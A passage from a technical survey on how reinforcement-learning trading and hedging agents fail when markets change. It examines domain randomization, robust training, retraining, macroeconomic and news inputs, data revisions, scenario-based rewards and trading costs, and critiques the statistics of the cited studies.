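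He also froze each policy and ran it on its own test year and every later year up to 2023, for 45 combinations of policy and year. The variance of losses was lower than under Black–Scholes in 36 of them and never significantly higher. The variance of all results was higher in 35, significantly so in 17. The agent's average result per episode was better than under Black–Scholes in 43 combinations, but its advantage in reward was much less stable. All of these tests used held-out historical data and mid-prices, with no trading costs.

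### An electricity trader on later and foreign prices

The choice of inputs affects how well a policy performs after a change of regime. Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet (2026) tested this in *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that runs a reservoir, pumping water uphill when electricity is cheap and releasing it through a turbine when electricity is expensive. They trained it on Belgian hourly prices from 2007 to 2009, chose among versions using prices from 2010 and 2011, and tested it on 2012 to 2025 and on 39 other European market zones. The later Belgian prices had a standard deviation of €72 per megawatt-hour, against €40 in training, and fell as low as −€500, while the training prices never fell below zero.

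The agents differed only in their market inputs. Absolute inputs give the price level, the hour and the day of the week. Relative inputs compare the current price with those of the past day and week, and show whether this hour of the day has recently been expensive. Forecast inputs predict the next 24 hours. Scores are profits as a percentage of what a trader with perfect knowledge of future prices would have made. The benchmark is a rule that pumps when the price is low compared with the previous 34 hours and releases when it is high.

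| Inputs | Belgium 2010–2011 (validation) | Belgium 2012–2025 | Median of 39 other zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 49.7 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| Absolute | 78.9 | 28.8 | 5.7 |
| Relative | 26.7 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Forecast | 54.9 | 33.4 | 26.8 |
| Absolute and relative | 81.5 | 49.9 | 39.8 |
| All three | 85.3 | 55.6 | 47.5 |

The policy with absolute inputs scored 75.3% on its training years and slightly more on the validation years, so it had not merely memorized the training prices. Its score fell by 50 points in the later period, while the simple rule's score fell by 12. This suggests that the later market was somewhat harder for any strategy, but that most of the policy's decline came from what it had learned.

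Relative inputs adapt to a new price level but leave out the size of price differences. Pumping and generating together waste 28% of the energy, so a sale makes money only if the price is at least 39% above the purchase price. A relative input can show that the price is high for the week, but not whether it is high enough to cover that loss. The policy with all three kinds of input beat the simple rule in about 38 of the 39 zones, but it earned less than 40% of the possible profit in 14 zones, including several Nordic zones where prices vary little within a day.

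Stock trading involves a similar choice, between observing prices and observing percentage returns. A share price of $300 may lie outside the training range when a daily gain of 2% does not. But using returns helps only with unfamiliar inputs. If a 2% gain used to precede further gains and now precedes losses, a policy that observes returns will still make bad trades.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains a policy in many varied simulated markets so that it does not depend on any one of them. Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues (2026), in *SAiFE-gym*, a library of simulated blockchain exchanges, provide a clear example. Their agent supplies assets to an exchange and earns fees from traders. At the start of each training run, the program draws the volatility of the asset's price from the range 0.01 to 0.05 and the base rate of incoming trades from the range 300 to 600. Both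 stay fixed until the run ends, and the agent does not observe them. Training then maximizes the average total reward over the draws:

max over π of E_θ [ E(r₁ + … + r_T | π, θ) ]

Here π is the policy and θ is the pair of drawn parameters. Chionas and colleagues test the policy at 20 combinations of the two parameters, 11 of them outside the training ranges. Testing outside the ranges is a good way to find where the protection ends, but all of these tests take place in the simulator.

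According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomization helps when the real system lies within or near the variations used in training, but too much variation makes a policy overcautious. Markets add another difficulty because they can change mid-episode. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, show why drawing the parameters once per simulated path is not enough. If volatility never changes within a path, each day's return helps the policy infer it. The policy then adjusts its positions more and more closely to that estimate and becomes slow to respond when volatility changes.

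Their remedy is to give volatility a 1% chance each day of being drawn again, which leaves about half of the simulated paths with no change over 64 trading days. They trained option-hedging policies with and without redrawing, let each policy observe 64 days at one volatility, and then changed the volatility as trading began. In the case where redrawing helped most, the risk score was 14.9 with it and 16.4 without it, where lower is better. Redrawing did worse in some calm markets, where the largest gap was 5.9 with it and 5.4 without it. Average scores in the simulators barely reflected these differences, since the two policies never differed by more than 0.04.

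Mueller and colleagues then tested both kinds of policy on real prices of S&P 100 stocks from 2016 to 2025, after fitting the range of volatilities to 2006–2015. They chose stocks that were in the index at the end of 2015, so the selection used no later information. All methods scored about the same on four of the ten option types they hedged, and the policy trained with redrawing had the lowest risk on the other six. In the 10% of test windows where volatility changed most, that policy again did best overall, while a standard formula with a recent volatility estimate beat the policy trained without redrawing on five of the ten types. This is good evidence for randomizing volatility in a way that allows sudden changes. However, the simulator always set the average return to zero, so the training offered no protection against a change in drift.

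### Adding generated crashes

A developer worried about a particular kind of market change can add examples of it to the training data. Choudhary, Orra and Thakur did this for crashes in *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (October 2025). They trained a diffusion model (described above) to generate sequences of stock returns for a chosen crash intensity, then added the generated crashes to a portfolio agent's historical training data. The agent divides its money among the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index, without borrowing or short selling, and pays 0.05% on each trade. The training data run from 2011 to 2023, and the test covers January 2024 to July 2025, including the fall in prices after the US tariff announcements of 2025.

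| Strategy | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with generated crashes | 59.5% | 1.91 | 15.8% |
| Same agent without them | 49.4% | 1.52 | 20.3% |
| Markowitz portfolio | 24.6% | 1.12 | 11.9% |
| Dow Jones index | 17.9% | 0.77 | 16.4% |

The Markowitz portfolio, a classical method that balances expected return against variance, had the smallest drawdown. The generated crashes appear to have helped the agent, but the evidence is weak. The test lasts 19 months, so each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.8. Comparing the two agents on the same days is more precise, but even if their daily returns had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios would be about 0.36, almost as large as the observed difference of 0.39. The maximum drawdown also depends on a single episode.

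Choudhary and colleagues describe the 2025 tariff crash as unseen but also list 2025 among the periods whose patterns the method uses. If the generator learned from 2025 prices, the crash in the test had already influenced training. They also list 2007 to 2009, although their data begin in 2011.

Even a clean version of the experiment would show protection only against crashes similar to those the generator produces. In the 2022 market that Zernikov studied, the index lost a fifth of its value, but volatility rose too little on falling days to cushion the option. A generator that learns mainly from 2008 and 2020, when prices collapsed and volatility soared, would give a hedging agent little practice for a year like 2022.

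### Robust training

Domain randomization maximizes the average result over a set of markets, so a policy can still do very badly in a few of them. Robust training maximizes the worst result instead:

max over π of min over P in U of E_P (r₁ + … + r_T)

Here P is a model of how the market behaves, and U is the set of models the developer wants to protect against. An adversary picks the model in U under which the current policy performs worst, the policy improves under that model, and the process repeats.

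The fund with 16% volatility illustrates how much value this loses. Suppose the agent knows only the range that contains the average return, because a year of prices is far too short to determine the exact figure. The table gives each policy's value, after the penalty for risk, for three possible average returns above cash.

| Training | Share in the fund | If the fund earns 8% | If it earns 4% | If it earns −4% |
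|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8% | 1.56 | 6.25% | 0% | −12.50% |
| Randomized from 4% to 8% | 1.17 | 5.86% | 1.17% | −8.20% |
| Robust from 4% to 8% | 0.78 | 4.69% | 1.56% | −4.69% |
| Robust from −4% to 8% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robust policy for the range from 4% to 8% gives up a quarter of the possible value in the best case and is optimal in the worst case. It still loses money if the fund earns −4%, because the range excludes that return. Widening the range to include it makes the agent hold only cash, since buying and short selling might both lose money. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this weakness in general terms.

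The hardest environments dominate training even when they are unlikely or observations soon rule them out. The paper instead prepares several policies, each suited to a different part of U.

Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, limit the adversary with two budgets. One restricts how much it can change the probabilities of the training paths, and the other how far it can move the prices on them. Training repeats four steps:

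1. Run the current policy on a batch of price paths and record the loss on each.
2. Give more weight to paths with above-average losses and less to the others, within the first budget.
3. Move the prices on each path slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, within the second budget.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce its loss on the altered batch.

For small budgets, they prove that the worst-case loss is approximately

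average loss + ε × (sensitivity of the loss to price changes) + c√τ × (standard deviation of losses across paths)

where ε is the budget for moving prices, τ is the budget for changing probabilities, and c is a constant. Robust training with small budgets is thus close to ordinary training with two added penalties, one for policies that react badly to small price changes and one for policies whose losses vary widely between paths.

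One test of the method used option hedging in a simulated market whose drift and average volatility changed steadily over eight blocks of data. The policy was trained on the first five blocks, and the sixth was used to choose the budgets. On the last block, robust training reduced CVaR by 19.2%, from 8.99 to 7.27, while the average result worsened by only about 1%. These conditions favor the method because the market kept changing steadily in the same direction, which was already visible in the sixth block.

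In a harder test, Schneider and colleagues fitted separate market models to the prices of five stocks in 2008–2019, 2020–2023 and 2024–2025, and used them for training, validation and testing respectively. Robust training gave lower risk than ordinary training in six of ten comparisons and the same result in three. Even this experiment tested on prices simulated by a fitted model rather than on real prices.

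Other researchers have applied the worst-case objective to disturbances in macroeconomic data and, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (2025), to price impact.

### Retraining

Retraining updates the policy with recent data, and online learning updates it continually as it trades. Neither requires a developer to guess what will change, but recent data are scarce. Schneider and colleagues balance sample size against outdated data by giving each past path a weight wₙ, with the weights adding up to one. The effective sample size is 1/Σwₙ², which is largest when all weights are equal. The error from outdated data grows with the weighted average age of the paths, which is smallest when all the weight is on the latest one. The best weights fall with age and can reach zero for the oldest data.

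In the drift example, suppose the fund's average return changes by half a percentage point a year, always in the same direction. An average over the last N years has a standard error of 16/√N points and lags behind next year's value by (N + 1)/4 points. The combined error is smallest, at 5.6 points, with about 12 years of data. That is more than the 4% return the agent is trying to estimate, so the agent can't work out how much to invest even with the best retraining schedule. Volatility is much easier to estimate. Three months of daily returns estimate a volatility of 16% with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a policy can follow changes in volatility within a quarter.

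Deep networks make the trade-off harder because they need a lot of data. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) find that longer training periods help complex forecasting models but also include data from outdated regimes. They therefore choose the model and the length of its training period together. Over three decades of US industry portfolios, this improved the out-of-sample R² of return forecasts by 14% relative to fixed training periods and models with explicit regimes, with large gains in recessions. The study covers forecasting, and a better forecast does not always lead to a better trading policy.

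Weighting recent data more heavily also helped modestly in Schneider and colleagues' simulated market, lowering the CVaR of ordinary training on the last block by about 3%, compared with 19.2% from the adversary. Mueller and colleagues point out that a policy retrained every day on a simulator with constant volatility would use a fresh volatility estimate but still choose its positions as if volatility could not change again. They did not test this because it would require training a separate policy for every stock and every date.

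Zernikov's tests already include yearly retraining, which did not prevent the loss in 2022. He also tested a three-coefficient correction to the Black–Scholes formula, fitted each time to only the previous year's data. Even with such recent data, it lost 2.30 units of reward relative to Black–Scholes in 2022, slightly more than the neural network's 1.91. Its results also varied more from year to year, from a loss of 4.24 in 2015 to a gain of 2.86 in 2020.

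## Missing macroeconomic data and news

Zernikov's hedging agent did badly in 2022 because none of its inputs showed how the market had changed. Inflation reports and interest rate decisions might have hinted at the change, but most trading agents observe only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. *Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Asset Allocation with Technical and Macro-Economic Analysis* (Jeon, Lee and Park, 2025) found few earlier reinforcement learning studies that gave the agent macroeconomic data.

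Adding the data looks like an easy fix, but an agent can lack macroeconomic information in two ways:

- The agent cannot see the information. A price-only policy may trade through a rise in inflation with no input that shows inflation.
- The simulator never produces the market moves that the information causes. A replay of low-inflation years contains few days, if any, on which an inflation report sent stocks and bonds down together.

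An extra input lets the agent see more, but it does not add any market moves to the simulator.

### Partial observability

When something the agent cannot see affects returns, the agent faces partial observability. The usual model has a hidden state, such as "inflation is driving markets", and observations that are more likely in some states than in others. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, applies this model to portfolio management. The agent keeps a belief b, a list of probabilities with one for each possible hidden state. After each new observation o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

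new b(s′) ∝ Z(o, s′) × Σₛ T(s, s′) b(s)

Here T(s, s′) is the probability that state s turns into state s′, and Z(o, s′) is the probability of observing o in state s′. The sum gives the probability of each state today, based on yesterday's belief. Multiplying by Z raises the probability of states that make the observation likely, and the agent then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

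Dixon restates two standard theorems. The first is that the best policy depends on the past only through the current belief. The second is that extra information can never lower the best achievable reward, because an agent can always ignore it. The second theorem assumes that the agent responds optimally to its information, but a trained agent has to learn its response from limited data and may learn to react to noise.

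An agent given macroeconomic data may still learn nothing about the conditions that matter. Suppose a developer adds inflation as an input and trains the agent by replaying market data from 2012 to 2018, when US inflation stayed below 3%. The policy will still produce a portfolio when inflation reaches 9%, but no training reward was based on that portfolio, so it depends only on how the neural network happens to extrapolate. A simulator that includes inflation shocks would provide the missing experience, but an agent that could not observe inflation would learn that bonds sometimes fall with stocks and would have to infer from prices when this was happening.

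### When stocks and bonds start to fall together

Consider a portfolio with 40% in stocks, which have a volatility of 16%, and 60% in bonds, which have a volatility of 7%. If ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the portfolio is

(0.4 × 16%)² + (0.6 × 7%)² + 2ρ(0.4 × 16%)(0.6 × 7%)

At a stock-bond correlation of −0.3, bonds tend to rise when stocks fall, and the portfolio's volatility is 6.5%. At a correlation of +0.5, volatility is 9.2%, although neither asset has become riskier. The agent would have to move about 30% of the portfolio into cash to bring volatility back to 6.5%.

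An agent that sees only prices detects the regime switch late. If it estimates the correlation from the last 60 trading days, half of its data still come from the old regime 30 trading days after the switch, and the estimate is only about +0.1. With a one-year window, the estimate takes six months to reach the same point.

Even an ideal agent needs time to detect a change in correlation. Suppose it knows that the correlation is always either −0.3 or +0.5 and that a switch happens about once in 1,000 trading days. After a switch to +0.5, each day of returns typically multiplies the odds in favor of +0.5 by about 1.43, so the odds become even after three to four weeks. An inflation report can shorten this delay if it helps distinguish between the regimes. A report that is three times as likely in the new regime as in the old one provides about as much evidence as three days of returns, and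 one that is 20 times as likely provides about as much as eight days.

The delay costs this portfolio little. At the risk aversion of 2 used earlier, the extra variance is equivalent to losing 0.43% a year, or less than 0.04% a month. The cost grows with the square of the position, so a fund that borrows to hold three times as much would lose the equivalent of nearly 4% a year. These figures leave out losses on the bonds themselves, which can be much larger.

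The ideal agent in this example starts with a model that allows a correlation of +0.5. An agent trained on a replay in which the correlation stayed near −0.3 has no experience of +0.5, and adding inflation as an input does not provide that experience.

Jeon and colleagues measured a real switch of this kind in the beta of long-term US Treasury bonds to stocks, which is the average percentage move in bonds that accompanies a 1% rise in stocks. The beta was −0.28 over the 92 weeks from July 2018 and +0.26 over the following 141 weeks.

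### Macroeconomic data as inputs

Jeon and colleagues built an agent that divides its money each week among four funds, which hold US stocks, long-term Treasury bonds, corporate bonds and Treasury bills, and pays 0.1% on each trade. They trained it by replaying historical prices from May 2012 to June 2018 and tested it on held-out prices from July 2018 to December 2022. Every version of the agent receives prices and volumes, most also receive ten technical indicators such as momentum and recent volatility, and some receive macroeconomic variables.

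| Inputs besides prices and volumes | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights, no learning) | 13.9% | 0.19 | 11.5% |
| Technical indicators | 17.0% | 0.24 | 12.0% |
| Macroeconomic variables only | 15.7% | 0.22 | 12.6% |
| Technical and all macroeconomic | 17.6% | 0.27 | 10.1% |
| Technical, inflation, new orders | 27.2% | 0.46 | 9.4% |
| Technical, inflation, labor market | 26.0% | 0.43 | 10.9% |
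| Technical, new orders, labor market | 24.2% | 0.44 | 6.9% |
| Technical, inflation, new orders, labor market | 15.6% | 0.24 | 8.4% |
| Technical, new orders, leading index | 6.1% | 0.01 | 11.0% |

"New orders" is a survey of US manufacturers, and the leading index combines several series that tend to change direction before the economy does. Adding all the macroeconomic variables raised the total return by only 0.6 percentage points over four and a half years.

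Jeon and colleagues conclude that choosing the right variables matters more than having many, but their results do not support this well. Agents given any two of inflation, new orders and labor market data returned between 24% and 27%, while the agent given all three returned 15.6%, less than the agent with no macroeconomic data. Random differences between training runs would easily produce such a pattern, and the paper gives only one result for each set of inputs. The best set also stands out only because the researchers compared 13 sets on the test period itself. Over four and a half years, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.47, roughly the difference between the highest and lowest ratios.

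The best agent adjusted its holdings of long-term Treasuries in the right direction, but only slightly. It held 28% and 30% in them during two falling markets when bonds still offset stock losses, and 26% in a later one when they did not, compared with 25% under equal weights. The breakdown by market phase contains an error, since two agents with different inputs have identical figures in every phase.

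### Company filings and news as inputs

News arrives faster than economic statistics and concerns individual companies, so it could in principle be more useful to a stock-picking agent. Nawathe, Panguluri and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, adding two kinds of text to price data for S&P 100 stocks. They scored company filings by counting positive and negative words, and news headlines with a language model trained on financial text. They trained on data from 2010 to 2017, tested on 2018 and 2019, and charged 1% on trades, which is high. The table gives the test Sharpe ratios for three types of neural network, each trained with two reward functions.

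| Network and reward | Prices only | With filings | With filings and news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, profit | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Recurrent, profit | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Fully connected, profit | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Convolutional, Sharpe ratio | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Recurrent, Sharpe ratio | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Fully connected, Sharpe ratio | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

Adding filings and news to price data improved the recurrent networks but made the other four slightly or clearly worse. The best agent used only prices. An equal-weighted buy-and-hold portfolio beat all of the agents, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.60. With two years of data, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 0.7, so the test could not have detected a modest benefit from filings and news.

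The data were also sparse. Sixteen of the 100 companies had no headlines, and the median company among the rest had headlines on 905 days in about a decade. To fill the gaps, Nawathe and colleagues carried each score forward and reduced it by about 80% a day. At that rate, a filing's score falls below 1% of its original value within three days and stays near zero until the next quarterly filing. The gains from filings must therefore come from a few days per quarter or from chance.

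*FinRL-DeepSeek* (Benhenda, 2025) used large language models, including DeepSeek V3, to read one randomly chosen news article per stock per day and rate the stock from 1 to 5. The program then changed the agent's orders by up to 10% based on the rating. For example, a rating of 5 enlarged a purchase by 10% and shrank a sale by 10%. One version of the agent, trained with a penalty for worst-case losses, also used a risk rating to adjust that penalty. The news could change the size of a trade but not its direction, and the policy could not learn its own response to the ratings because they were not among its inputs.

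The results were mixed:

- After training on 2019 to 2022, news raised the standard agent's return in a test on 2023, but the agent still trailed the Nasdaq-100 index.
- After training on 2013 to 2018, news made the results worse in every comparison in a test on 2019 to 2023.
- After five times as much training, news lowered the standard agent's information ratio from 0.0100 to −0.0093 but raised the risk-averse agent's from −0.0148 to 0.0078.

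The information ratio is the average return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If these are daily ratios, as their size suggests, the standard error over five years is about 0.03, larger than any of them. When Benhenda reduced the maximum change in an order from 10% to 0.1%, the standard agent's ratio still moved from 0.0100 to −0.0011. Such a small change in orders can hardly have that effect, so the difference probably comes from randomness in training. The paper does not state any trading costs, and the language models' training data may have covered events after the articles appeared.

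Such gaps are common in research on language-model agents. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that test these agents on their own trading decisions. Only 50 reported keeping training and test data in time order, and only 47 reported explicit trading costs.

Dixon's own experiment suggests that the form in which an agent receives macroeconomic data may matter. His agent does not use reinforcement learning. A language model reads market and macroeconomic data and estimates the probabilities of five states (an AI boom, a soft landing, an inflation shock, a recession and a crisis). The agent uses these probabilities to forecast returns and choose a portfolio of seven stocks, gold and long-term Treasuries. With market data alone, the Sharpe ratio was 1.60. Feeding macroeconomic variables directly into the return forecasts lowered it to 1.46, while using the estimated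 probabilities raised it to 1.68.

This fits the theory of beliefs, in which the agent should first work out the state of the economy and then act on it. But the data run only from June 2024 to June 2026, so each ratio has a standard error of at least 0.7. The beliefs were also inaccurate. The model gave the crisis state an average probability of 55%, but when Dixon later labelled the periods by their returns, he counted only a third as crises. He adds that a short list of states can itself mislead, because a single "inflation shock" state combines inflation during strong growth with inflation during a slump, which call for different portfolios.

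### Release dates, revisions and too few episodes

Replaying past prices shows the agent what traders saw at the time, but replaying economic statistics often does not, for two reasons.

Statistical agencies publish figures after the period they cover. The US consumer price index for June 2022, which put annual inflation at 9.1%, came out on July 13. A replay that dates the figure to the start of June lets the agent trade on it six weeks early.

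Agencies also revise their figures. In August 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employers had 818,000 fewer workers in March of that year than its monthly reports had shown. An agent that observes the corrected series in a replay reacts to weakness that the official data did not show at the time. Inflation data are less of a problem because the agency does not normally revise the basic price index.

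Researchers can keep later revisions out of training and testing by using vintages, which are snapshots of the data as they stood on a given date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archives them in ALFRED. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a paper on inflation forecasting, part of a model's advantage in tests on revised data can come from patterns that were not in the figures available when it made the forecast. *MACROCAST* (2026) fits econometric models to each vintage and generates synthetic training series from them, so later revisions never enter the training. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) notes that econometricians have studied revisions for decades and asks how large pretrained forecasting models should learn from them.

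These errors widen the gap between the historical test and paper trading, where the agent receives only first releases. Jeon and colleagues carried each released value forward until the next release, which handles delays correctly if the dates are right. They do not say whether they used first releases or revised figures, but their source was FRED, the St. Louis Fed's main database, which normally supplies the latest revision.

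Even with data vintages, an agent has too little macroeconomic experience to learn from. The training period that Jeon and colleagues used contains about 320 weekly decisions but only 74 monthly inflation reports, and no recession or surge in inflation. The United States had twelve recessions between 1948 and 2020, only three of them after 2000. An indicator that is equally likely to move up or down before each recession has a 1/4 probability of moving the same way before all three. Among 46 independent indicators of this kind, 11 or 12 on average would look like perfect recession signals by luck.

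### A price generator driven by macroeconomic indicators

One response to this shortage is to generate market histories for economic conditions that did not occur. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* does this with 46 indicators from FRED. The researchers selected the indicators by their correlation with later returns and removed those that largely duplicated others. They do not say whether this selection used returns from the test period.

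The indicators are inputs to a generative adversarial network, which pairs a neural network that produces artificial data (the generator) with another trained to distinguish that data from real data. The generator uses a sequence of indicators and past prices to produce new prices for the funds. A developer can therefore change the indicators and get prices that might have occurred with them.

At each training step, an adversary shifts the indicators by a limited amount in the direction that most hurts the trading agent, and the generator turns the shifted indicators into prices. The shifts are meant to account for published statistics lagging behind the economy, which means true conditions may differ from the published ones. The trading agent can buy a single fund, sell it short or stay out. Training it to do well against the adversary is a version of the worst-case objective described above.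 Each side trains against an average of the other's past policies, so that neither keeps adapting only to the other's latest one.

The agent observes its own position and technical indicators calculated from prices, but not the 46 indicators. A belief network summarizes the hidden market conditions. In theory, this belief is a probability distribution over the true state of the economy. However, the network often failed to learn with the wrong training target, so the researchers used a five-day moving average. The belief is therefore closer to a summary of the recent market than to an estimate of inflation or growth. The system mainly addresses the market moves missing from the simulator, and the agent still has to infer their economic causes from prices.

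The researchers trained a separate agent for each of nine funds, covering three US stock indices, gold, industrial metals, natural gas, a mix of commodities, the yen and the pound. They trained on data from before 2018, validated on 2018 to 2020 and tested on 2021 to 2024. The reward includes trading fees, but the paper does not give the rate. The last column of the table below shows the mean of the nine funds' annual returns.

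| Version | S&P 500 fund: annual return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Nine funds: average annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 7.72% | 0.82 | 25.4% | −0.2% |
| Standard deep Q-learning | 7.94% | 0.84 | 19.6% | 9.7% |
| Belief network and self-play only | 9.62% | 1.29 | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Full system without the generator | 8.05% | 0.89 | 16.1% | 8.9% |
| Full system without the adversary | 7.23% | 0.78 | 17.6% | 12.0% |
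| Full system without averaged opponents | 5.63% | 0.69 | 24.3% | 9.1% |
| Full system | 12.31% | 1.20 | 12.0% | 16.5% |

The full system did better than versions with a component removed. Without the generator, the adversary can only add noise to the agent's observations, and the policy became too cautious on some funds. On gold it earned 1.37% a year, against 8.96% for the full system. Without the adversary, the indicators are shifted by random noise.

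The full system was not the best on every measure. The version with only the belief network and self-play had a higher Sharpe ratio on the S&P 500 fund and a higher return on gold (9.25%). A baseline that adds random disturbances returned 15.70% on the commodity mix, compared with 15.29% for the full system. Other methods had smaller drawdowns on gold, natural gas, the yen and small US companies.

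The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The paper reports p-values of 0.00195 for most comparisons of annual returns. This is 1/512, the smallest value that a one-sided test on nine pairs can give. It shows only that the full system had higher annual returns on all nine funds. The test assumes nine independent results, but the three stock indices move closely together, as do several of the commodities. The figures for the pound fund without the adversary are identical to those of an unrelated baseline, probably because of a copying error.

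The length of the test is also uncertain. The S&P 500 rose 57% between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024, or about 14% a year by the paper's non-compounding formula. The paper's buy-and-hold return is only 7.72%, so the test seems to cover only part of those four years. Holding the index for all four would have earned more than the full system's 12.31%.

The paper also presents its results as evidence that the system copes with extreme events such as the COVID pandemic. But the March 2020 crash falls in the validation period, so the test doesn't measure how the system handles an unseen crash of that kind. The case study labelled as the pandemic covers metal prices in 2022, when inflation and interest rates rose quickly.

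### Scoring decisions on scenarios that did not happen

In *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout*, Bendatu and Lu (2026) train an agent that moves through historical days in order, but its reward for each decision comes from simulated versions of the next day. This keeps training closer to historical data than generating whole price histories, which can drift far from real markets.

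On each day, the program describes current conditions using macroeconomic shocks, recent returns and policy texts. It finds the most similar earlier days and, for each one, collects a set of next-day returns that a model has derived from that day's economic conditions. The reward is the portfolio's average return over a sample of these scenarios, minus penalties for the worst scenarios and for trading. When the program rates conditions as stressful, it scales the scenario returns down, which makes risky positions less rewarding.

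This creates a mismatch. Bendatu and Lu train two networks, an actor that chooses the portfolio and a critic that estimates the future reward from each state. The critic learns from the target

reward + δ × (critic's value of the next state)

where δ is a discount factor slightly below one. The reward comes from the scenarios, but the next state comes from history.

For example, suppose the scenarios show an average loss of 5%, but on the recorded day the portfolio gained 1% and reached a new high. The critic values the new high at 0.10 and a portfolio 5% below its peak at 0.02, because a portfolio below its peak has less room for further losses. With δ = 0.99, the mixed target is −0.05 + 0.099 = 0.049. If the scenario also determined the next state, the target would be −0.05 + 0.020 = −0.030. The critic therefore learns that a risky position is good, because heavy losses in its training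 data are followed by new highs.

The mismatch arises only if the next state depends on the latest returns, for example through the agent's record of its own gains and losses. If it does, the critic converges to the values of a market that does not exist. Bendatu and Lu bound the error by the product of δ/(1 − δ), the distance between the real and scenario return distributions, the effect of returns on the state, and the effect of the state on the critic's value. At δ = 0.99, δ/(1 − δ) is 99, so a small daily mismatch can build up into a large error.

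Their remedy is to calculate a second next state, the one that would follow if the average scenario return had occurred. The critic's target is then a weighted average:

target = reward + δ × [(1 − β) × value after the recorded day + β × value after the average scenario]

Averaging the scenarios loses the spread between them, since a 10% gain and a 10% loss average out to no change. The bound is smallest at β = A/(A + B), which balances the two errors, where A is the squared distance between the real and scenario distributions and B is the variance of the scenarios. The scenario state should therefore get more weight when the two distributions differ more.

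The method was tested on 31 groups of 10 to 20 US stocks or funds. Training used data from 2009 to 2017, validation used 2018 and 2019, and the test used held-out prices from 2020 to 2023. The table shows median results.

| Group | Sharpe: equal weights | Sharpe: replay agent | Sharpe: scenario agent | Drawdown: replay agent | Drawdown: scenario agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-volatility stocks | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 42% | 24% |
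| Low-volatility stocks | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 34% | 16% |
| General stocks | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 41% | 17% |
| Market and sector funds | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 37% | 18% |

The agent trained by ordinary replay did no better than equal weights in any group. The scenario agent did better in every group, but it also traded far less, changing its weights by about 0.5% of the portfolio a day, compared with 16% to 30% for the replay agent. Some of the improvement may come from trading less alone.

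The researchers then added the components one at a time. The median Sharpe ratio over all groups was 0.46 for the replay agent, 0.51 with scenario rewards, 0.65 after they added penalties for trading and extreme positions, and 0.81 with the corrected next state. The correction seems to matter about as much as the penalties, but its effect depends heavily on β. On high-volatility stocks, the Sharpe ratio was 0.74 at β = 0, 0.53 at 0.25, 0.78 at 0.5 and 0.52 at 0.75. The theory predicts a smooth trade-off with one best value, so swings this large suggest noise of about 0.2, more than the 0.16 credited to the correction.

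Bendatu and Lu also report that their "scenario-to-real gap" fell from 0.526 for the replay agent to almost zero. This figure compares a policy's score on the scenarios with its score on recorded prices, so it covers only part of the sim-to-real gap.

The scenarios can't differ much from past events. The program groups shock days by type, and it found 38 days of geopolitical and oil shocks between 2009 and 2023, only 14 of them in the training period. It did not match March 2020 to any earlier type of shock, and in such cases it uses the nearest days it has. The agent still limited its losses in that crash, but more likely because it was cautious in general than because it had trained on similar scenarios.

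## Missing market impact and trading costs

In Bendatu and Lu's experiments, the agent trained by replay changed 16% to 30% of its portfolio every day. If trading costs five basis points (0.05%) of the amount traded, turnover of 20% a day costs 2.5% a year, more than the 1.56% that the best position was worth in the drift example.

Unlike the errors described so far, which concern price movements that the agent doesn't affect, trading costs and market impact come from the agent's own trades. A simple replay leaves most of them out.

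### What a trade costs

A market order executes immediately at the best available prices, while a limit order waits to trade at a price the trader sets. The spread is the difference between the best bid and the best ask. An agent that buys and later sells with market orders pays the whole spread, half on each trade, plus broker and exchange fees.

Delay adds to the cost because the price can move between the decision and the trade. A careless replay lets an agent use the closing price to decide and then buy at that same price. Fast traders can also fail to get their orders filled. Noble and colleagues found that about a quarter of order-book events arrive within roughly 29 microseconds of the previous one, too soon to be a reaction to it. Many come from traders racing to act on the same signal. In one of their case studies, the strategy's order fails if the next event arrives within this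 time. They expect failures to be most common when the signal is strong, because strong signals attract more competitors. A replay that fills every order therefore overstates profits most on the trades with the strongest signals.

When a large order exceeds the number of shares available at the best price, it fills only partly or continues at worse prices. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* reproduces a snapshot of Amazon's order book from June 2012, in which sellers offered 100 shares at $223.95 and more at prices up to $224.40. A buyer of 1,000 shares would have paid $224.21 each on average, 12 basis points above the best price.

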